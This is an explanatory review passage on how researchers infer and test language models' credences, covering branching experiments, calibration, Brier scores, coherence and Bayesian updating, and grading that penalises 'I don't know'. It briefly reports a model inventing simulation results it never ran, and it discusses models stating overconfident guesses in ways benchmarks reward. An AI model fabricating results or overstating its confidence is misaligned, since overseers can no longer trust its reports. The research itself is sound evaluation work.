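The good predictions might reflect the cases more than the models. An elderly patient with diabetes is at higher risk than a healthy young one, so any sensible system will tend to give the elderly patient higher probabilities and recommend screening more often. To find out whether z describes a particular model's state, we have to keep the case the same and let the state vary.

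Smolin and Wilder did this by branching. They asked Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 to reason about how likely an event was, without asking for a figure. They collected five reasoning texts for each of 30 cases per subject, then continued from each text five times, asking for a probability each time.

About half of the variance in the reports for one case came from which reasoning text preceded them. For example, suppose the reports are 30% and 50% after one text, and 50% and 70% after another. The averages for the two texts, 40% and 60%, are each 10 points from the overall average of 50%, and each report is 10 points from the average for its own text. Ignoring a correction for small samples, the texts therefore account for half of the variance.

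In a second experiment, the researchers collected 20 reasoning texts per case and asked all sixteen questions after each. A value of z inferred from some of the answers after one text usually predicted the other answers after that text better than it predicted answers after a different text. Both texts were about the same case, so the extra accuracy must have come from something that changed with the reasoning. This is the best evidence in the study that z is more than a summary of the patient. The value still predicted answers after a different text better than chance, as we would expect if conversations with the same model start from similar beliefs.

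### The weights or the conversation

If a model's credence depends on what it has just written, it is unclear whether the belief belongs to the weights or to one conversation. The figure of one half doesn't settle this, because it leaves out the variation between cases. Suppose a model's reports average 10% for one patient and 60% for another, and vary by only a few points for each. The reasoning text could explain half of that small variation, while the weights and the patient's details explain nearly everything else.

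*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews candidates for what has a model's beliefs. The weights are hard to describe with one set of beliefs because they can produce very different behaviour in different contexts. The hardware is also a poor candidate, since one conversation may move between data centres and a single chip may process many conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin consider the "virtual instance" more promising. This is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware.

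In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers prefers to attribute "quasi-beliefs" to the whole conversation thread, even if the company switches to another model partway through. Beckmann and Butlin object that the new model receives only the text and has to compute its own activations from it. In one experiment, Claude needed a line to rhyme with "grab it" and represented the word "rabbit" before it began writing the line. A model that took over after the first two words might choose "habit" instead. Researchers could apply the branching method here by letting a second model answer after the first model's reasoning and checking whether z still predicts the second model's decisions.

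Other experiments show that both the weights and the conversation affect the beliefs a model shows. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained ten models on short reactions that expressed one core belief, and the models' choices shifted towards that belief even in situations far from those in the reactions. The belief must have been in the weights, since training changed nothing else. But the shift was only 44–88% as large when a model played roles not used in training.

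A long conversation can also change what a model says and does. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, questioned models before and after they debated moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model. After ten rounds, GPT-5's stated positions had shifted in 54.7% of cases and its actions in 40.6%. The shift in stated positions after reading long political texts was smaller, at 13.5% for GPT-5 and 27.2% for Grok 4. These were mostly questions of value, and the models had no new measurements or test results to learn from, so credences in plain facts may be more stable.

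We can predict a model's answers without attributing each belief to either the weights or the conversation alone. We can roughly predict what a model will say about a new patient from its weights, and we can predict it better by also using the conversation once the model has reasoned about the case. A claim about a model's credence should therefore specify the text that preceded the question, just as a claim about its knowledge should specify the budget for deriving statements.

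### Priorities instead of probabilities

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, by Gabriel Freedman and Francesca Toni, also infers something unobserved from choices, but it looks for priorities instead of a credence. A model has to choose between two options, such as two drugs, each with a rating of low, medium or high on four attributes. Freedman and Toni fit the equation

logit P(A) = β₀ + Σ βₖdₖ

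where dₖ is how many steps better option A is than option B on attribute k, and βₖ is the weight that the model seems to give that attribute. Suppose that the weights are 1.5 for efficacy and 1 for safety, that β₀ is 0, and that drug A is one step better on efficacy but two steps worse on safety. The sum is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the chance of choosing A is about 38%. Safety contributes most towards choosing B, so it is the "driver" of the predicted choice.

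The study tested four families of models, each in two settings, on choices about drugs, public policies and software. The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weighted all the attributes equally. But the attribute the models named as having mattered most matched the one inferred from their choices only 61.0% of the time.

Some of these mismatches occurred when two attributes were almost equally important. In the quarter of problems where the top two attributes were closest in importance, the named attribute differed from the driver 42% of the time, compared with 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. Freedman and Toni therefore also removed attributes from the descriptions. In 314 cases where the named attribute and the driver differed, removing the driver changed the choice 59% of the time, and removing the named attribute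 changed it 36% of the time. The models' choices were therefore a better guide to what mattered than their explanations.

This need not conflict with the finding that one reported probability captures over 90% of the predictive power, because a model can report how likely something is without being able to report why it chose as it did. The 90% figure also applies only to the strongest of the nine models, whereas Freedman and Toni tested smaller ones, such as GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B.

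The identification problem also applies to the priorities. A high weight on safety could mean that the model cares about safety for its own sake, or that it believes safe drugs lead to better health over five years, the stated goal. Freedman and Toni attribute only a weak, local kind of belief to the model. The priorities varied somewhat across different orderings of the same problem and across repeated runs, and the study did not test whether they fit with anything else the model believes about the world.

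### What the latent number leaves out

The scale of z comes from the model's reports, because the method assumes that they average out at z. The decisions alone could not fix the scale, because doubling logit(z) for every case and halving every β would leave all the predicted choices the same. We can compare z with the facts, but if the reports are systematically too high, z will be too high as well. The ranking of cases and the differences between framings are safer results. If a model needs a higher z to accept a bet than to choose screening, this remains true under any rescaling of z that preserves the order of cases.

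One number also doesn't capture how firmly the model holds a belief. Suppose two observers start with no view about a coin, and one sees one head in two tosses while the other sees 20 heads in 40. Both should give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. If it lands heads, the first should raise their estimate for the following toss to 60%, and the second only to about 51%.

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models make this distinction. They gave nine open models either a list of 64 tosses or just the numbers of heads and tails, then showed them more tosses. They used the change in the models' estimates to calculate how many new tosses the old evidence was worth. The right answer is 64 in both cases. When the models answered without reasoning first, the list was worth between 20 and 53 tosses and the totals between 9 and 151, depending on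 the model and the question. Larger models were no closer to 64.

Three of the models also answered after reasoning, and both forms of evidence were then worth 58 to 67 tosses, because the models wrote down the counts and added the new ones. Smolin and Wilder's prompts ask for reasoning too, so their models might also do well at revising beliefs. Their questions don't test this, because each case comes with all its evidence at once. The questions also cover only binary events and single-step decisions. An agent that works on a program for hours has to track and revise many related beliefs, and a method for single decisions may not predict its actions as well.

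The value of z also does not show whether a model's beliefs are coherent with each other, which Friedman and Duede discuss as a condition for belief. Because all sixteen questions concern the same event, they would not reveal the contradiction if a model answered them consistently at z = 0.7 but also gave a 70% chance that the patient has healthy kidneys.

Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. An ordinary program that calculates a patient's risk of kidney disease and compares it with the stated threshold would pass the kidney tests perfectly. An interpretationist could say that this program has a very simple belief about each patient. A representationalist would first ask whether the risk score represents the patient's condition or is just a number that the program compares with another number.

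## Checking a language model's confidence against the truth

Researchers can compare a model's confidence with the facts without first settling whether the model has beliefs. They need a numerical confidence for each answer and a way to tell which answers are right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) made this comparison at Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using models with 0.8 to 52 billion weights. Most of these models had been trained only to predict text.

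### Asking a model about its own answers

The researchers started with multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so each answer was a single token. The largest model's probabilities for the letters closely matched how often those options were right. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt, but it also depended on the format. When "none of the above" replaced the last option, the largest model chose it too rarely, and both accuracy and calibration fell.

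For open questions, such as trivia and arithmetic, the model first wrote an answer. Kadavath and colleagues then gave it the question and its answer in a new prompt, and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They call the model's probability for "(A)" P(True). Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were right much more often than the model's answers in general. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped. For example, if it has named Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe once as the third US president, there is reason to doubt Monroe.

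They also tested whether a model can predict how likely it is to answer a question correctly before it proposes an answer. They call this probability P(IK), for "I know". They had the model answer each trivia question 30 times and trained an extra output to predict the share of right answers. The largest model's P(IK) was 18% when it was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. This rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the training had included only questions without added text.

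P(IK) contains a little information about the particular model, beyond how hard a question is for any model. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models that had learned from different text. On questions that only one of them answered correctly, that model's P(IK) averaged 46–48% and the other's about 41%. A high P(IK) also need not mean that the model knows the answer, because a model that picks a random number from 1 to 100 when asked for a composite one will be right 74% of the time.

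### Calibration error and the Brier score

Suppose that a model gives 30 answers, which we group by its stated confidence. The numbers are invented:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0 points | 0.25 |
| 70% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 10 points | 0.25 |
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 20 points | 0.25 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share correct, weighted by group size. Here it is (0 + 10 + 20)/3, or 10 percentage points.

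The Brier score is the average squared error of the individual probabilities:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − cᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and cᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. In the 90% group, the seven right answers contribute 0.01 each and the three wrong ones 0.81 each, for an average of 0.25. The other two groups also average 0.25, so the Brier score is 0.25. The model would have got the same score by giving 50% confidence for every answer. Its answers are right more often when its confidence is higher, but its overconfidence cancels this benefit in the score.

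If the model had given confidences of 50%, 60% and 70%, its calibration error would have been 0 and its Brier score about 0.233. If it had given 60% for every answer, its calibration error would still have been 0, because 18 of the 30 answers are right, but its Brier score would have been 0.24. The Brier score therefore reflects how informative the confidence is, while calibration error does not. In small groups, confidence and accuracy can also differ by chance. A model with a true success rate of 90% gets seven or fewer out of ten right about 7% of the time.

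A model's P(IK), its estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, can rank questions well and still be poorly calibrated. After training on trivia alone, the largest model ranked arithmetic questions with an AUC of 0.928, but its Brier score was 0.194. Adding arithmetic and two other tasks to the training raised the AUC to 0.987 and cut the Brier score to 0.042. Much of the original error therefore came from probabilities that were too high or too low, rather than from ranking the questions in the wrong order. On tasks the model wasn't trained on, P(IK) was mostly too low.

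### What later training does to calibration

Training a model to predict text tends to make it calibrated. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if multiplying all of a model's higher probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, training will tend to make that change. Reinforcement learning instead rewards whole answers. The paper reproduces OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

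Kadavath and colleagues found the same problem in a chat model trained on people's ratings. They largely fixed it by raising the temperature, a setting that flattens a model's probabilities. A temperature of T raises the odds between two options to the power 1/T. At their value of 2.5, a 97% preference for one of two options becomes 80%, and 50% stays at 50%. The same value worked on three tests. Because raising the temperature doesn't change the order of the options, the training on ratings seems to have exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information in it. They warn that more intensive training could do damage that no temperature would repair.

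*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that models systematically overestimate how likely they are to be right. It suggests this is partly because people who rate answers often prefer fluent, confident ones, so training rewards a confident tone.

### Which number is the model's confidence?

There are three common choices:

| Number | How researchers get it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
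| Token probability | Read the model's probability for an answer | It depends on wording, and many companies don't release it |
| Reported probability | Ask the model how likely the answer is | It is more generated text and varies between runs |
| Agreement between samples | Ask many times and count the most common answer | A consistent error looks like knowledge |

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a way to get a credence from token probabilities. We ask the model "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all the replies that assent, do the same for those that dissent, and ignore the rest:

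credence in p = assent / (assent + dissent)

Suppose we ask a model whether 1,597 is prime. It assigns a probability of 0.60 to "Yes", 0.24 to "It is prime", 0.06 to "It is not prime", 0.04 to "No" and 0.06 to evasive replies. Excluding the evasive replies, its credence that 1,597 is prime is 0.84/0.94, or about 0.89. Counting only "Yes" and "No" would give 0.60/0.64, or about 0.94. Hofweber and colleagues leave out replies such as "I am certain that it is" so that we can still check whether such phrases match the credence. They accept that the method fails for a model that lies, because it covers only the beliefs that a model's answers reveal.

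Confidence is also harder to measure when a model thinks before answering. If it has just written out a proof that 1,597 is prime, the probability of "Yes" will be close to 1, even if it would have reached the opposite conclusion on some other runs. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) observes that one answer usually dominates a model's output, and therefore measures how consistently the model gives that answer in different contexts.

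Disagreement between samples can reveal that a model doesn't know the answer, but a model can also repeat the same wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. When they asked it ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it always said 2 or 3, so at least five answers gave the same wrong number. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) tries to catch such errors by also checking whether the model is right about neighbouring facts.

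Hofweber and colleagues also argue that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, because its internal states are meant to fit the text, whether or not the text is true. Further training for truthfulness can change that. If they are right, GPT-4's probabilities were best calibrated when it had no credences. This is possible because credences can be inaccurate and a text predictor's probabilities can be accurate without being credences, so good calibration would not be evidence of belief.

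### Truth, action and coherence

Whichever number we choose, there are three separate things to check. Take a model that estimates the chance that patients are ill:

- **Truth.** The model gives 90% to many patients, of whom only 70% are ill. It is overconfident.
- **Action.** The model's goal is to win money and it reports 60% for a patient, but it refuses a two-to-one bet that the patient is ill.
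- **Coherence.** The model gives a 60% chance that a patient is ill and, in another conversation, a 50% chance that the same patient is healthy. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, use these figures to show that such a model is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

A model can be calibrated and still incoherent. Suppose that 60% of one group of patients are ill and 40% of another group of the same size, and that the model assigns each patient the chance of illness for their group. When asked for the chance that a patient is healthy, it assigns 50% to everyone. That number is also calibrated, since half of all the patients are healthy, but the two numbers for each patient add up to 110% or 90% instead of 100%.

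Coherence has some connection with truth. Hofweber and colleagues cite a 1998 theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, under which any incoherent set of credences can be replaced by a coherent set that has a better Brier score whatever the facts are. For example, suppose a model has credence 0.6 that a patient is ill and 0.5 that the patient is healthy. Changing these to 0.55 and 0.45 reduces the total squared error from 0.41 to 0.405 if the patient is ill, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if the patient is healthy. The improvement is certain but tiny, and a coherent model can still be badly wrong.

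### How coherent are recent models?

Filbry and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B about future events. They tested three rules:

- Describing an event differently should not change its probability.
- The probabilities of all the possible outcomes should add up to 1.
- A broader event should be at least as likely as a narrower one. For example, a film cannot be more likely to score 95% or higher with critics than to score 90% or higher.

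When each question had its own conversation, almost every model broke every rule in more than half of the scenarios. When all the questions came in one conversation, Gemini broke a rule in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma in one.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting representation shared across conversations. Random variation may explain part of the result. In the diagnosis tasks described earlier, reports about the same case typically varied by about 10 percentage points between runs, and two such reports will rarely add up to exactly 100%. Within one conversation, a model that has said 60% can subtract it from 100%. The good results therefore show that a model can keep its numbers consistent when they appear in the same conversation. Agreement between separate conversations would be stronger evidence of a stable credence.

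Researchers have also tested whether models revise their probabilities coherently when they receive evidence. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) had models state their prior probabilities for four hypotheses and how likely the evidence was under each. Bayes' rule then determines what the new probabilities should be, and they call any deviation from it the information processing gap. Some ways of presenting the evidence produced nearly exact updates, but with others the models seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often led to better results on the task.

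Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 20% chance of having a disease, and that a test is positive for 90% of ill people and 30% of healthy people. After a positive result, Bayes' rule gives 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or 43%, but the model answers 70%. If the test is actually positive for only 10% of healthy people, the right figure is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. The model's update is then incoherent but almost correct, because the error was in its 30% estimate. This does not conflict with Joyce's theorem, under which some coherent set of credences is better, but not necessarily the set derived from the model's own mistaken inputs. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong. In experiments with biased coins, Gupta, Corona and colleagues, in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, also traced most deviations to poor starting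 probabilities.

Thinking makes models much better at the calculation itself. Filbry and colleagues described an invented world with eight classes of protein, gave models the results of up to six experiments, and asked for the probability of each class. Without thinking, the models were far from the right answers, but the newest open models came very close with it. A harder version required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but made up the results without running one. When it could run Python code, it ran the simulation and nearly matched the correct probabilities. The prompts supply every probability needed for the calculation, so these tests measure skill at calculation rather than the quality of the model's own confidence.

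We can also check a model's beliefs for incoherence without knowing the right answer. A rational agent cannot predict the direction of its next change of mind, because if it expected to become more confident tomorrow, it should already be more confident today. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) used this principle to test reasoning models. The models overreacted to new data, especially at the first step, when the data largely replaced their earlier beliefs.

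### Grading that never rewards "I don't know"

A perfectly calibrated model can still state many falsehoods. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Its probabilities are reasonable, but if it states one of those dates, it has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove a more general result about facts that follow no pattern. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a model trained only to predict text to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

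Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always beats abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

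In 2026, *Nature* published a version of this work as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence target t, and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

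p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

Under ordinary grading, the model scores 18 points on the 30 questions in the table above by answering all of them. With a target of 75%, it should answer only the ten questions where its confidence is 90%. It gets seven of these right and three wrong, for 7 − 9 = −2 points, so it would have done better to say "I don't know" every time. This kind of grading can reveal overconfidence without asking the model for any probabilities.

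The argument is a better explanation of why models guess than of why they sound sure. Under ordinary grading, a model could answer "30 September", add that it is only 10% confident, and still earn the point if the date is right. Something else must discourage models from stating their doubt, plausibly the raters' preference for confident answers. If so, changing the benchmarks will not be enough. Kalai and colleagues concede that their scheme treats all errors as equally bad and leaves out other ways of expressing doubt, such as giving fewer details or asking a question. Penalising wrong answers also requires a grader who knows which answers are wrong.

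### What text alone can reveal

It is often impractical to check whether a model's statements are true. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, argue that without such checks, a supervisor who sees only the model's text cannot reliably distinguish knowledge from plausible invention. They recommend that companies release the entropy of each token along with the text. Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability across possible tokens. It is zero if one token had a probability of 1, and high if many tokens were about equally likely.

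They give two proofs. One concerns a question such as "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" The study exists in world A but not in world B.

1. The model sees only the question, so it gives each reply the same probability in both worlds.
2. To be honest in world A, it must give the right answer with a probability above one half.
3. To be honest in world B, it must say that it doesn't know with a probability above one half.
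4. The two probabilities would add up to more than 1, so the model cannot be honest in both worlds.

The proof is valid, but it does not support releasing entropy. If the same model receives the same question in both worlds, its token probabilities and their entropy are also the same. In this example, the model has no information about which world it is in, so nobody can recover that from its internals. A real study would usually leave traces in the training text, but then the model would differ between the two worlds. The definition of honesty also does not allow for a reply such as "I think there was such a study, but I'm not sure".

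The other proof concerns training. If a supervisor has no practical way to check an answer, the answer earns the same reward whether it is true or invented, so the model cannot learn to tell the two apart from that reward. This holds for answers that nobody checks, but developers can train on questions with known answers and hope that the model generalises to others. P(IK) generalised unevenly. The version trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic questions well, but its AUC was only 0.606 on the task of predicting the last word of a passage.

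Mason and Anand also ran an experiment with four open models of 4 to 8 billion weights. Half of the 200 questions had known answers, and the other half had none, because they were about such things as invented people or future events. Entropy separated the two kinds of question with an AUC of 0.757, while no single feature of the text exceeded 0.70. They then used entropy or the length of the answer to choose which answers to check:

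| Share of answers checked | Accuracy, chosen by length | Accuracy, chosen by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| 10% | 79.2% | 81.7% |
| 20% | 82.8% | 86.7% |
| 30% | 87.6% | 90.2% |

Entropy was better every time, by 2.5 to 3.9 points, but length, which is a feature of the text, was also useful. Checking a random 30% of the answers and correcting every error found would be expected to raise accuracy to only about 83%. The experiment also left out the most obvious text-only test, asking the same question several times, as with Kalai's birthday.

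Mason and Anand found that the models reported the highest confidence when they were making things up. Reported confidence had an AUC of only 0.28 to 0.36 as a guide to accuracy. They say little about how they measured this, so the result needs to be replicated, especially with larger models. If it is right, it counts against their conclusion, because a supervisor could get an AUC of 0.64 to 0.72 from text alone by ranking the answers in reverse order of confidence.

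They reply that training can change any feature of a model's text, whereas standard training cannot change entropy without affecting correctness. The GPT-4 charts make this doubtful, since they show that reinforcement learning made the model's token probabilities a worse guide to accuracy. Changing the temperature also changes the entropy without changing which token is most probable. Mason and Anand found that invented references had lower entropy than real ones, so a supervisor who took low entropy as a sign of knowledge would trust the wrong references.
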